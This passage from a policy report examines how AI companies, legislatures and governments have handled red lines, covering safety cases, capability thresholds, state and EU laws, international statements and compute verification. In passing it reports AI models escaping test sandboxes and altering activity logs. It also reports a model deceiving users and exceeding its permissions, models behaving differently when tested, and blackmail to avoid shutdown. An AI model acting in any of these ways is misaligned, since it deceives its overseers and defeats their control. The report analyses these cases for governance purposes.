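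None of these numbers measures whether a company meets the Beijing requirement of approval. A company could meet it even if Claude led 90% of the work, as long as a manager signed off each project. To check that the sign-off involved real review, an auditor could count how often reviewers rejected or changed Claude's proposals and measure how long they spent on each decision.

Anthropic has adopted one measure that is much easier to check. It now waits 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, and Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. A fixed wait has more effect as development accelerates, adding about 12% to a four-month development cycle but 50% to a four-week one, and no chain of models can produce more than one generation every 14 days. Although this is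 a process rule, it limits how fast a developer can go, and nobody has to define self-improvement to apply it. The difficult part is deciding what counts as a new model, since companies update their models constantly.

### Safety cases before training continues

Capability thresholds depend on someone testing the model at the right moment. OpenAI's agents had escaped during such a test, and in September 2026 an internal research model got limited internet access through a faulty setting. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October without live internet access, as Singh reported for Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

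During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that a safety case for AI could yet be as rigorous as one for a nuclear plant.

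Under the procedure, according to the Chinese journalist Bu in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team must document how it trains the model to behave, how it contains it and how it monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The run also pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw that undermines the safety case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

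The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Such a threshold protects the other measurements, which are of little use if the model behaves differently when tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

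Safety cases still require someone to decide how much risk is tolerable. Safety-critical industries have long used them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), but the word "acceptably" in the definition of a safety case leaves the standard open. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with not posing "unacceptable risk". In nuclear power, a public authority decides what is acceptable. At OpenAI, the company's own executives have the veto, although a committee of the board of the foundation that oversees the company also has access to the documents.

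OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. On 16 November it had signed agreements with four outside assessors to examine models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess claims about, for example, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' safeguards.

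In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but argues that they lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. None of the assessors appears to have the power to stop a run, so their influence depends on what they publish and whether executives act on it.

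### Limits or triggers for more process

The pauses of 2026 were real, but published thresholds caused few of them.

| Decision | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Did a published threshold play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspends internal access to a long-running model, by July | Failures that its existing tests had missed | Until it had new tests and monitoring | No |
| OpenAI pauses training and delays its largest run, August | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks for most affected training, until 28 August for the largest run | Partly |
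| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models, September | A research model got internet access | Until 1 October | No |
| OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deception and exceeding its permissions in tests | Permanent for that model | No |
| Anthropic postpones initial training of its next model, November | A wish for better security and alignment | At least six weeks | No |

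Most of these decisions followed model behavior, although the frameworks set their levels mainly by capability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during ordinary staff work that OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Mowshowitz, quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the interview, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

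The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a red line holding. OpenAI had built and tested the model and planned its release, then withheld it because of the test results. But the company's framework has no level for dishonesty that would have required this decision. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. OpenAI also kept the underlying system and hopes to train future models from it.

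Someone who thinks that thresholds work can point to what OpenAI gave up. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. It also delayed its most valuable product and restricted the abilities that made the product distinctive. Without a published definition of Critical, OpenAI could have released Astra with a few reassuring remarks about safety, and journalists would have had nothing to compare them with. Because of the threshold, it had to make a finding and explain what it had done in response.

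The sceptical reading is that companies change or loosely interpret thresholds once they become inconvenient. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved self-replication out of the part of their frameworks that triggers safeguards while models were getting better at it. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a Critical level for persuasion that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The 2025 version removed the persuasion category, which OpenAI argued did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz finds this argument unconvincing and reports that OpenAI's own o3 model recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as a research category.

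A company can have good reasons to revise a rule that it wrote before it understood the hazard, and some of these changes may have been improvements, but the company also benefits from the revision. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without adequate protection, provided that it publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its announcements about Astra, but two companies with similar clauses could keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other while each claimed to be the more careful.

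The sceptics are right that the thresholds have not worked as limits, since neither company has permanently given up an ability because a model crossed one. The thresholds have worked better as triggers for stronger safeguards, which Opus 4 and Astra both got before anyone had proved that the models would cause harm. The evidence for this comes mostly from the companies themselves, and it covers a period when they were also under pressure from embarrassing incidents.

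### A proposed ceiling on ability

At the end of November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a capability limit. OpenAI wants shared industry standards to restrict how far AI may exceed human ability. It argues that people could lose control of even a system that fully shared their intentions if it became far more capable than they could understand. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each agreed level. For the first level, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

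OpenAI proposes to set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight. Unlike most tests of dangerous ability, perplexity is a single continuous number that falls steadily during training, so a regulator could in principle see a level approaching.

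Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. It depends on the text used for the test and on how each company's software divides words into pieces. It also does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model much more capable without changing how well it predicts text. OpenAI published its models' scores over time to encourage a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

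Perplexity also has no known relationship to catastrophe, so a level based on it would be as arbitrary as a limit on computing power. A crude limit can still be useful if everybody can see it, but companies would have to agree on a common test text and let an outside party run the test. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the levels and what part governments would play. It also wants the industry to raise the levels as confidence in safety techniques grows. That makes them capability thresholds, though shared ones that no company could relax alone.

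## What legislatures and governments adopted when asked for prohibitions

OpenAI did not say what governments would do about its proposed levels, but some legislatures had already tried to set their own limits. The California and New York legislatures both passed bills forbidding the release of models that posed unreasonable risks, but each governor kept the ban from taking effect. The European Union bans particular uses of AI and requires developers of the most capable models to assess the models' risks. Heads of government have signed several statements on dangerous AI since 2024, but none is a binding prohibition.

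### California drops its release ban

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, passed the California legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer could not release such a model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill's process rules also required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, pay for a yearly outside audit.

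"Unreasonable" is a standard in Louis Kaplow's sense, so a court would have decided what it meant case by case. Courts do this routinely in negligence cases, though usually after an accident. The bill listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. A judge would therefore have applied the law largely by examining the developer's procedures. The ban would still have covered more than procedure, because a judge could have found a planned release too dangerous even if the developer's paperwork was complete.

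Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed it. His main stated objection was to the size threshold. He wrote that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider where people would use a model.

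A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but focuses even more on the largest companies, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but the law contains no ban on releasing models.

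The size threshold therefore can't fully explain the veto. A defender of Newsom could fairly answer that a crude threshold matters less when crossing it only means having to publish a report, just as exam scores are a better trigger for safeguards than for a ban. But that objection is to the ban's severity, and a more exact definition of the danger would not have resolved it.

### New York replaces its own law

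New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out much like SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

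Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its entire text with California's law. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised on a version that used much of the Californian text and kept several provisions from New York's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that it would be amended, and signed the amendment in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

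The amending bill, published on the New York State Senate's website, replaces the first version and drops its ban on releasing dangerous models. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody's life is in immediate danger.

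One clause still prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but it doesn't have to describe what the model can do. This prohibition is almost purely procedural, since the state can block a model over a missing form but has no equivalent power to block one for being too dangerous.

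The definitions in the new law are in some ways better than those in scientists' proposals. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. Information doesn't count if people could get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). The comparison is therefore with a world without such models, a point the uplift studies left open, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that last year's chatbot would have given it too. However, the definition only determines which risks a developer must write about.

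The act may bring limits back in another way, because the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level would then be a legal duty, at least for models with some connection to New York, and a court could decide whether the partial pause in August 2026 amounted to a halt. But the company writes its own framework and may change it at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have dropped its unconditional pause without breaking this law. The risk of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises.

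The reporting duty would have covered little of what happened in 2026. Developers normally have to report an incident only if it involves a death, an injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents altered some records of their activity during a test of hacking ability, so a lawyer could argue that the company had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Neither the intrusions in Anthropic's tests nor the one at the Medicare portal seems to qualify. An analysis by Gomez and others, which Schwab and colleagues cite, likewise found that California's similar law has no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count.

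Illinois has since enacted a third law, SB 315, which adds audits. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits of developers' procedures, but SB 53 left them out. If auditors use the developer's own framework as their standard, a clean audit is evidence that the company followed its thresholds, but not that the thresholds are in the right place.

The sponsors of all three laws don't seem to regard them as sufficient. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked the AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Wiener, whose ban on release Newsom had vetoed two years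 earlier, was among the five signatories.

### The European Union: bans on uses, duties on models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a list of practices in Article 5. They include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, emotion recognition at work and in schools (with medical and safety exceptions), and manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An investigator can usually tell whether a company has scraped faces, because there is a database to find. The manipulation ban is harder to apply, since somebody has to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation and how much harm is significant.

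Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models rather than listing forbidden abilities. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, gives more detail and names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as risks to assess. Each signatory defines its own risk levels and promises not to proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable.

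The EU's approach looks like the American one, but under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also require a developer to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which the American states cannot do. Based on its own evaluation, the Commission can therefore stop a developer who has completed every required step. Of the evaluation bodies in the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the Commission's AI Office can act on its findings.

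| Text | Limit on releasing a dangerous model | Who decides what is too dangerous | Maximum penalty, first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Ban where the risk is unreasonable | A court | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training |
| California SB 53 (2025) | None beyond the developer's own framework | The developer | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Ban where the risk is unreasonable | A court | $10 million |
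| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | None beyond the developer's own framework | The developer | $1 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | The developer first, then the Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

The Commission's power is discretionary, so developers get little advance notice of where the limit is. Officials weigh the evidence about one model at a time, which is a form of licensing after the fact. The power also works only if they are willing to recall a product that millions of Europeans use, probably made by an American company, on evidence that the company will dispute.

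### What twenty middle powers have banned

Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in the rules of twenty jurisdictions. Ninety forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. About half of the use bans (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans (about five). Some of the jurisdictions are still debating their main AI bill. About half of the use bans include some way of detecting breaches, compared with two fifths of the capability bans.

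A use ban is therefore the most enforceable kind of limit these governments have written, but even use bans are thinly policed. Of all 127 prohibitions, 56% don't mention who would notice a breach. Most of the others rely on the regulated company to monitor itself, and only about eight name an outside monitor.

Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no means of detection. Conditional bans, which allow an activity if certain requirements are met, specify one more often. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to where the rules come from: absolute bans are mostly in criminal codes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans mostly belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors and records. If they are right, a ban becomes easier to enforce as governments add process rules around it.

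The missing detection clauses matter less for some offences than for others. Murder statutes don't specify a means of detection either, but police can investigate because there is a body. Someone who finds a fake nude image of herself online can complain. But when a model becomes able to help with a biological weapon, there is no victim to complain, so enforcing a limit on that ability depends far more on someone having a duty to check for it.

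The study found almost no national practice on the catastrophic risks that the Beijing scientists had in mind. It records one prohibition on helping with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive hacking by AI. No prohibition in the sample defines the capability level at which it takes effect. A legislator would need tests that measure uplift to apply the word "substantially", but such tests appear in only two documents, the EU's code of practice and a paper on the British AI Security Institute's approach to evaluations.

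Where governments have addressed loss of control, they have described it in four incompatible ways:

- Emirati ethics guidelines forbid AI systems from autonomously hurting or deceiving people;
- New South Wales has an assessment framework for its own agencies that covers limits on self-replication and a working kill switch;
- Indian guidelines require human approval for critical actions;
- the EU's code asks a developer not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable.

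An inspector could easily test the kill switch, but the Emirati wording is an outcome rule with no obvious test. Ten of the 24 capability limits are Emirati, and they come from a body of rules that mostly uses "should". Most prohibitions in Japan and Taiwan are written as process requirements. They order a company to take certain steps, and a company that takes them has complied even if the harm then happens.

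The study understates existing restrictions. It leaves out defence and national security rules, which may include some of the restrictions on weapons work. Making a biological weapon is also already a crime in most countries, with or without AI. The missing rules are those for companies that build AI models, and the government of a country without such companies may see little point in writing them.

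### Eighteen days without two models

In June 2026, a US government directive based on disputed evidence led Anthropic to disable two of its models for 18 days. No American statute defined a level of danger that the models had to stay below, so the government acted without a red line. To do this, it needed a legal or practical hold over the company and a reason that officials found convincing.

Anthropic obeyed an order to switch off a model, which is good evidence that governments can enforce more than paperwork. It is weaker evidence that a red line could work, because outsiders had no published limit to compare the models with. They couldn't tell whether the order followed from a sound warning, a misunderstanding or a political quarrel.

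Eighteen days is also too short to settle most disputes about what a model can do. Even the eight-week laboratory trial of novices was inconclusive. A government must therefore choose between waiting for such evidence, which means acting too late, and acting without it, which will sometimes be a mistake. A published limit can't remove that choice, but it can focus the developer and the government on the same question, such as whether a model scored above a stated mark, and it gives a court something to review afterwards.

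### What governments have agreed with each other

The clearest understanding between the United States and China, the two countries that build frontier AI, dates from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They could probably agree on this principle because it is easy to define. However, it has no means of verification. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites a researcher who found both countries integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

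The report describes how a Chinese-American group of experts proposes to build on this understanding. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants an explicit ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure.

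Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed these ideas. President Donald Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. The experts' other main proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. After Trump and Xi met in late September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. A hotline helps only if both sides answer it, and Chinese officials refused American calls during the 2023 dispute over a suspected spy balloon.

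The strongest demand from a senior UN official came on 7 September 2026, when Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that develop AI or are part of its supply chains to agree on international red lines. He said that a system that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, is "AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

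An investigator can observe Türk's examples, and by the first one OpenAI's research model was too powerful in July. But whether a system escapes depends on how well it is contained as well as on the system itself. Claude models reached the real internet in April because of a faulty network setting and used only basic techniques. Blackmail has so far appeared mainly in tests that researchers designed to tempt models into it. As with the replication experiments, this raises the question of whether a violation inside such a test counts.

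Two weeks later, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The leaders of the United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models, did not sign, nor did those of Britain, France, India and Japan.

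The leaders cite AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real computers, and say that AI must stay under human control. They ask companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The statement contains no prohibition, and convening states is the only consequence it proposes for crossing a threshold.

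A body that can call a meeting could still be useful, because states that disagree about where a limit belongs might agree on when they need to talk. OpenAI's own thresholds similarly worked better as triggers than as limits. The leaders left open who would set the thresholds and how the institution would learn that a company had crossed one.

Campaigners asked for more. On 24 September, AI Safety Connect and two of the groups behind the Global Call, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, issued a statement on limiting recursive self-improvement. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a response to the leaders from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reports that Türk had also asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, called the leaders' requests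 excellent first steps. He wanted governments to fund hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and warned them against shielding AI companies from liability.

The American government instead chose a voluntary accord, which Trump called morally binding. He and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Euronews' headline, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), describes it fairly. The accord sets rules for process, has no regulator, and is weaker on paper than the New York law that the same companies will have to obey from January.

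### The end-2026 deadline

The Global Call's deadline for an agreement on red lines is the end of 2026. By late November governments had not opened negotiations, and that month's events made it very unlikely that they would do so in time.

On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers had not intended it to adopt a treaty or binding rules, according to a Romanian report, Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. When the summit closed, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wanted it to contain, including common approaches to testing,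 transparency requirements and independent evaluation, but no red lines. The only prohibition Guterres supported in Bridgetown was on autonomous weapons. Two days earlier, diplomats in Geneva had extended talks on those weapons until 2028 without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the request. Even if governments meet his timetable, their framework for managing risks will come about a year after the Global Call's deadline.

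The most concrete idea in Bridgetown came from the host, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she said that this had to be a condition of the sale. A small country could put such a clause in a contract without waiting for a treaty, and could check compliance by using the switch. The clause would protect Barbados from a model it had bought, but not from an agent attacking a Barbadian bank from a server elsewhere.

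Two days after the summit, a General Assembly committee voted on an AI text from Russia. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI for development and didn't concern red lines. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies. The European Union objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process, and Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The division over such a mild text suggests that governments are far from agreeing on prohibitions.

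### Hard to specify, or unwelcome?

There are two main explanations for this record. The first, from the theory section, is that legislators adopt process rules because they can't say in advance which models would cause a catastrophe. The second is that companies lobby against limits and governments fear falling behind each other. Both predict mostly process rules, so telling them apart requires looking at cases where their predictions differ.

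If governments' choices depended only on how hard outcomes are to specify, they would ban whatever they could define clearly. Article 5 of the EU's law and the middle powers' use bans partly fit this pattern. The middle powers also provide a rough test of the effect of lobbying by national champions, because they host no frontier developer. If lobbying were the main cause, these countries should have written more limits on what models can do than California and New York did, but they have written very few.

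This isn't a clean experiment, because American companies lobby abroad and countries without a frontier developer may hope to attract or grow one. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked the EU to replace its planned rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, when French and German start-ups were building such models. Schwab and colleagues offer a third explanation, that legislatures prohibit things they can add to existing law, such as criminal law or online safety rules. That would explain why few governments banned loss of control, which didn't fit into any existing law.

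If politics were the whole explanation, even clear limits would fail whenever somebody powerful objected to them. The nuclear understanding and the New York negotiation both support this. Human control over nuclear launch is the easiest proposed limit to define, yet two years later it is still only a principle that two leaders endorsed. In New York, the difficulty of defining "unreasonable risk" might explain removing the ban, but not cutting the fine for a missing report by 90%.

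In the American states, the difficulty of specification probably came first and explains why the bans were vague, while politics then better explains why the states dropped them instead of repairing them. Nobody could write down a level of danger, so the drafters of both bills chose "unreasonable risk" and left the courts to decide what it meant. That made the bans easy for companies to attack as unpredictable. Neither governor responded with a sharper ban. Newsom vetoed California's bill, and Hochul asked for the text of California's later law, which had no ban in it.

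Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. On that view, adopting process requirements instead of prohibitions was not a defeat, because legislators chose the part of the problem they could check. The weakness of the American laws would then be that they contain little enforceable process, since no state official can block a model.

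Better evidence would come from what happens to a limit that is already precise. For example, a bill could adopt the owner's-consent test for break-ins and hold the company liable whether or not anyone intended them. If the bill passed where "unreasonable risk" had failed, the obstacle would have been the difficulty of specification, but if companies and governments resisted it just as hard, the obstacle would be political. Changes between a draft and the final law are also evidence. Replacing a vague word with a number suggests that legislators had trouble defining the limit, whereas lower penalties or an exemption for the largest companies would suggest that the obstacle was political power.

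Australia may be the first to test whether prohibitions fail because they are hard to word. After the Medicare break-in, its government promised mandatory safety standards and is weighing the change to criminal law that its home affairs minister wants. Australia has no frontier developer to protect, the act is easy to describe, and the victim was the government. If the bill keeps the standards and reporting duties but drops the criminal offence, difficulty with the wording would be a weak explanation.

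## Whether compliance could be checked: technical studies and researchers' views

Enforcing a prohibition requires someone who can tell whether a company or rival government is complying. An inspector could examine the computing power a developer uses, the abilities its model shows in tests, how the model behaves in use, and the developer's own procedures. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure but the least informative about danger.

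### Counting chips and hours

The computing power used to train a model is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they ran. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it manages 40% of that in practice, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, and 100,000 chips would need about a month. Equipment on that scale fills large buildings and comes from a few suppliers, so an inspector could count the chips.

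*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) work out how one country could check what another does with its chips. Both assume that a rich and capable government is trying to cheat, which is a harder problem than supervising a domestic company.

Inspectors would start by finding the chips, which Scher and Thiergart think could begin immediately if governments opened their data centres. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. Future chips could also be located by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world. No signal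 travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A cheat could defeat this check by extracting the secret key with which the chip signs its replies and having another machine answer in its place.

The next step is to check what the chips computed. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, operators would declare the work done on each large cluster. Inspectors would rerun random samples of that work on computers both sides trust and compare the results. Sampling works much better here than in the search for rare failures, because a large secret training run would take up a large share of the records. If 2% of the entries were false, an inspector who checked 150 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). This assumes that a rerun exposes every false entry, but a cheating operator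 might fabricate records that pass, and nobody has yet developed reliable tests for such forgeries.

Power meters and other sensors would show whether the chips had done more work than the operator declared. The site would pass if the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

Measurements of this kind always have some error, which matters more as data centres grow. At a site with 100,000 of the chips described above and sensors accurate to within 5%, the operator could hide about 6 × 10²⁵ operations over a year within the margin of error. That is less than California's threshold but six times the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

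An agreement could avoid some of this guesswork by restricting how chips connect. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry a chatbot's answers but are far too slow for the data that a big training run must send between groups. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see the developer's code.

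*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which inspectors would continuously monitor declared clusters, and owners would have to switch off any hardware for which the treaty's technical body couldn't get sufficient assurance of compliance. This puts the burden of proof on the owners. The treaty would also be very expensive if the monitoring technology arrived late, because the same chips run services that people already use.

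### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group the options into six layers, each of which could in principle detect a violation without the others.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Which code and data a chip used | Unsolved security problems; owners may have to replace existing chips |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
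| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether the total amount of work fits | Imprecise, and needs trusted computers to analyse the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know | Depends on how many know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies can find | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

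The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but the technical ones probably can't yet withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and a competitor's chip security technologies. If inspectors decided that they couldn't trust existing chips, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The grants the study lists for one of the most promising families of monitoring devices totaled $4.1 million in 2024. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In August 2026, Amodo's advocacy piece *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* still called for governments to support the development of such tools.

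The layers are useful together because a violator will look for the weakest point. Even perfect monitoring of known data centres achieves little if nobody is looking for hidden ones. Staff can help with both tasks, since a government would need many people to tamper with chips or build a secret site.

Whistleblowing depends heavily on how many people know what a laboratory is doing. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one would. For a hand-picked team of 20, the chance would be 18%. The 94% figure is too high because real colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions aren't independent. Whistleblowing will also become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know about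 the work.

### Why a measurable limit can miss the harm

Even a perfect count of the operations a developer used would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. Baker and colleagues write that, after verifying that a developer used fewer than a set number of operations, one still needs a separate analysis of whether that rule addresses the original worry. They treat writing effective technical rules as an unsolved problem outside their study.

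Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development through international approval of safety cases. They found this too difficult to analyse with the current understanding of AI safety, so they studied computing power instead, using the size of a training run as a proxy.

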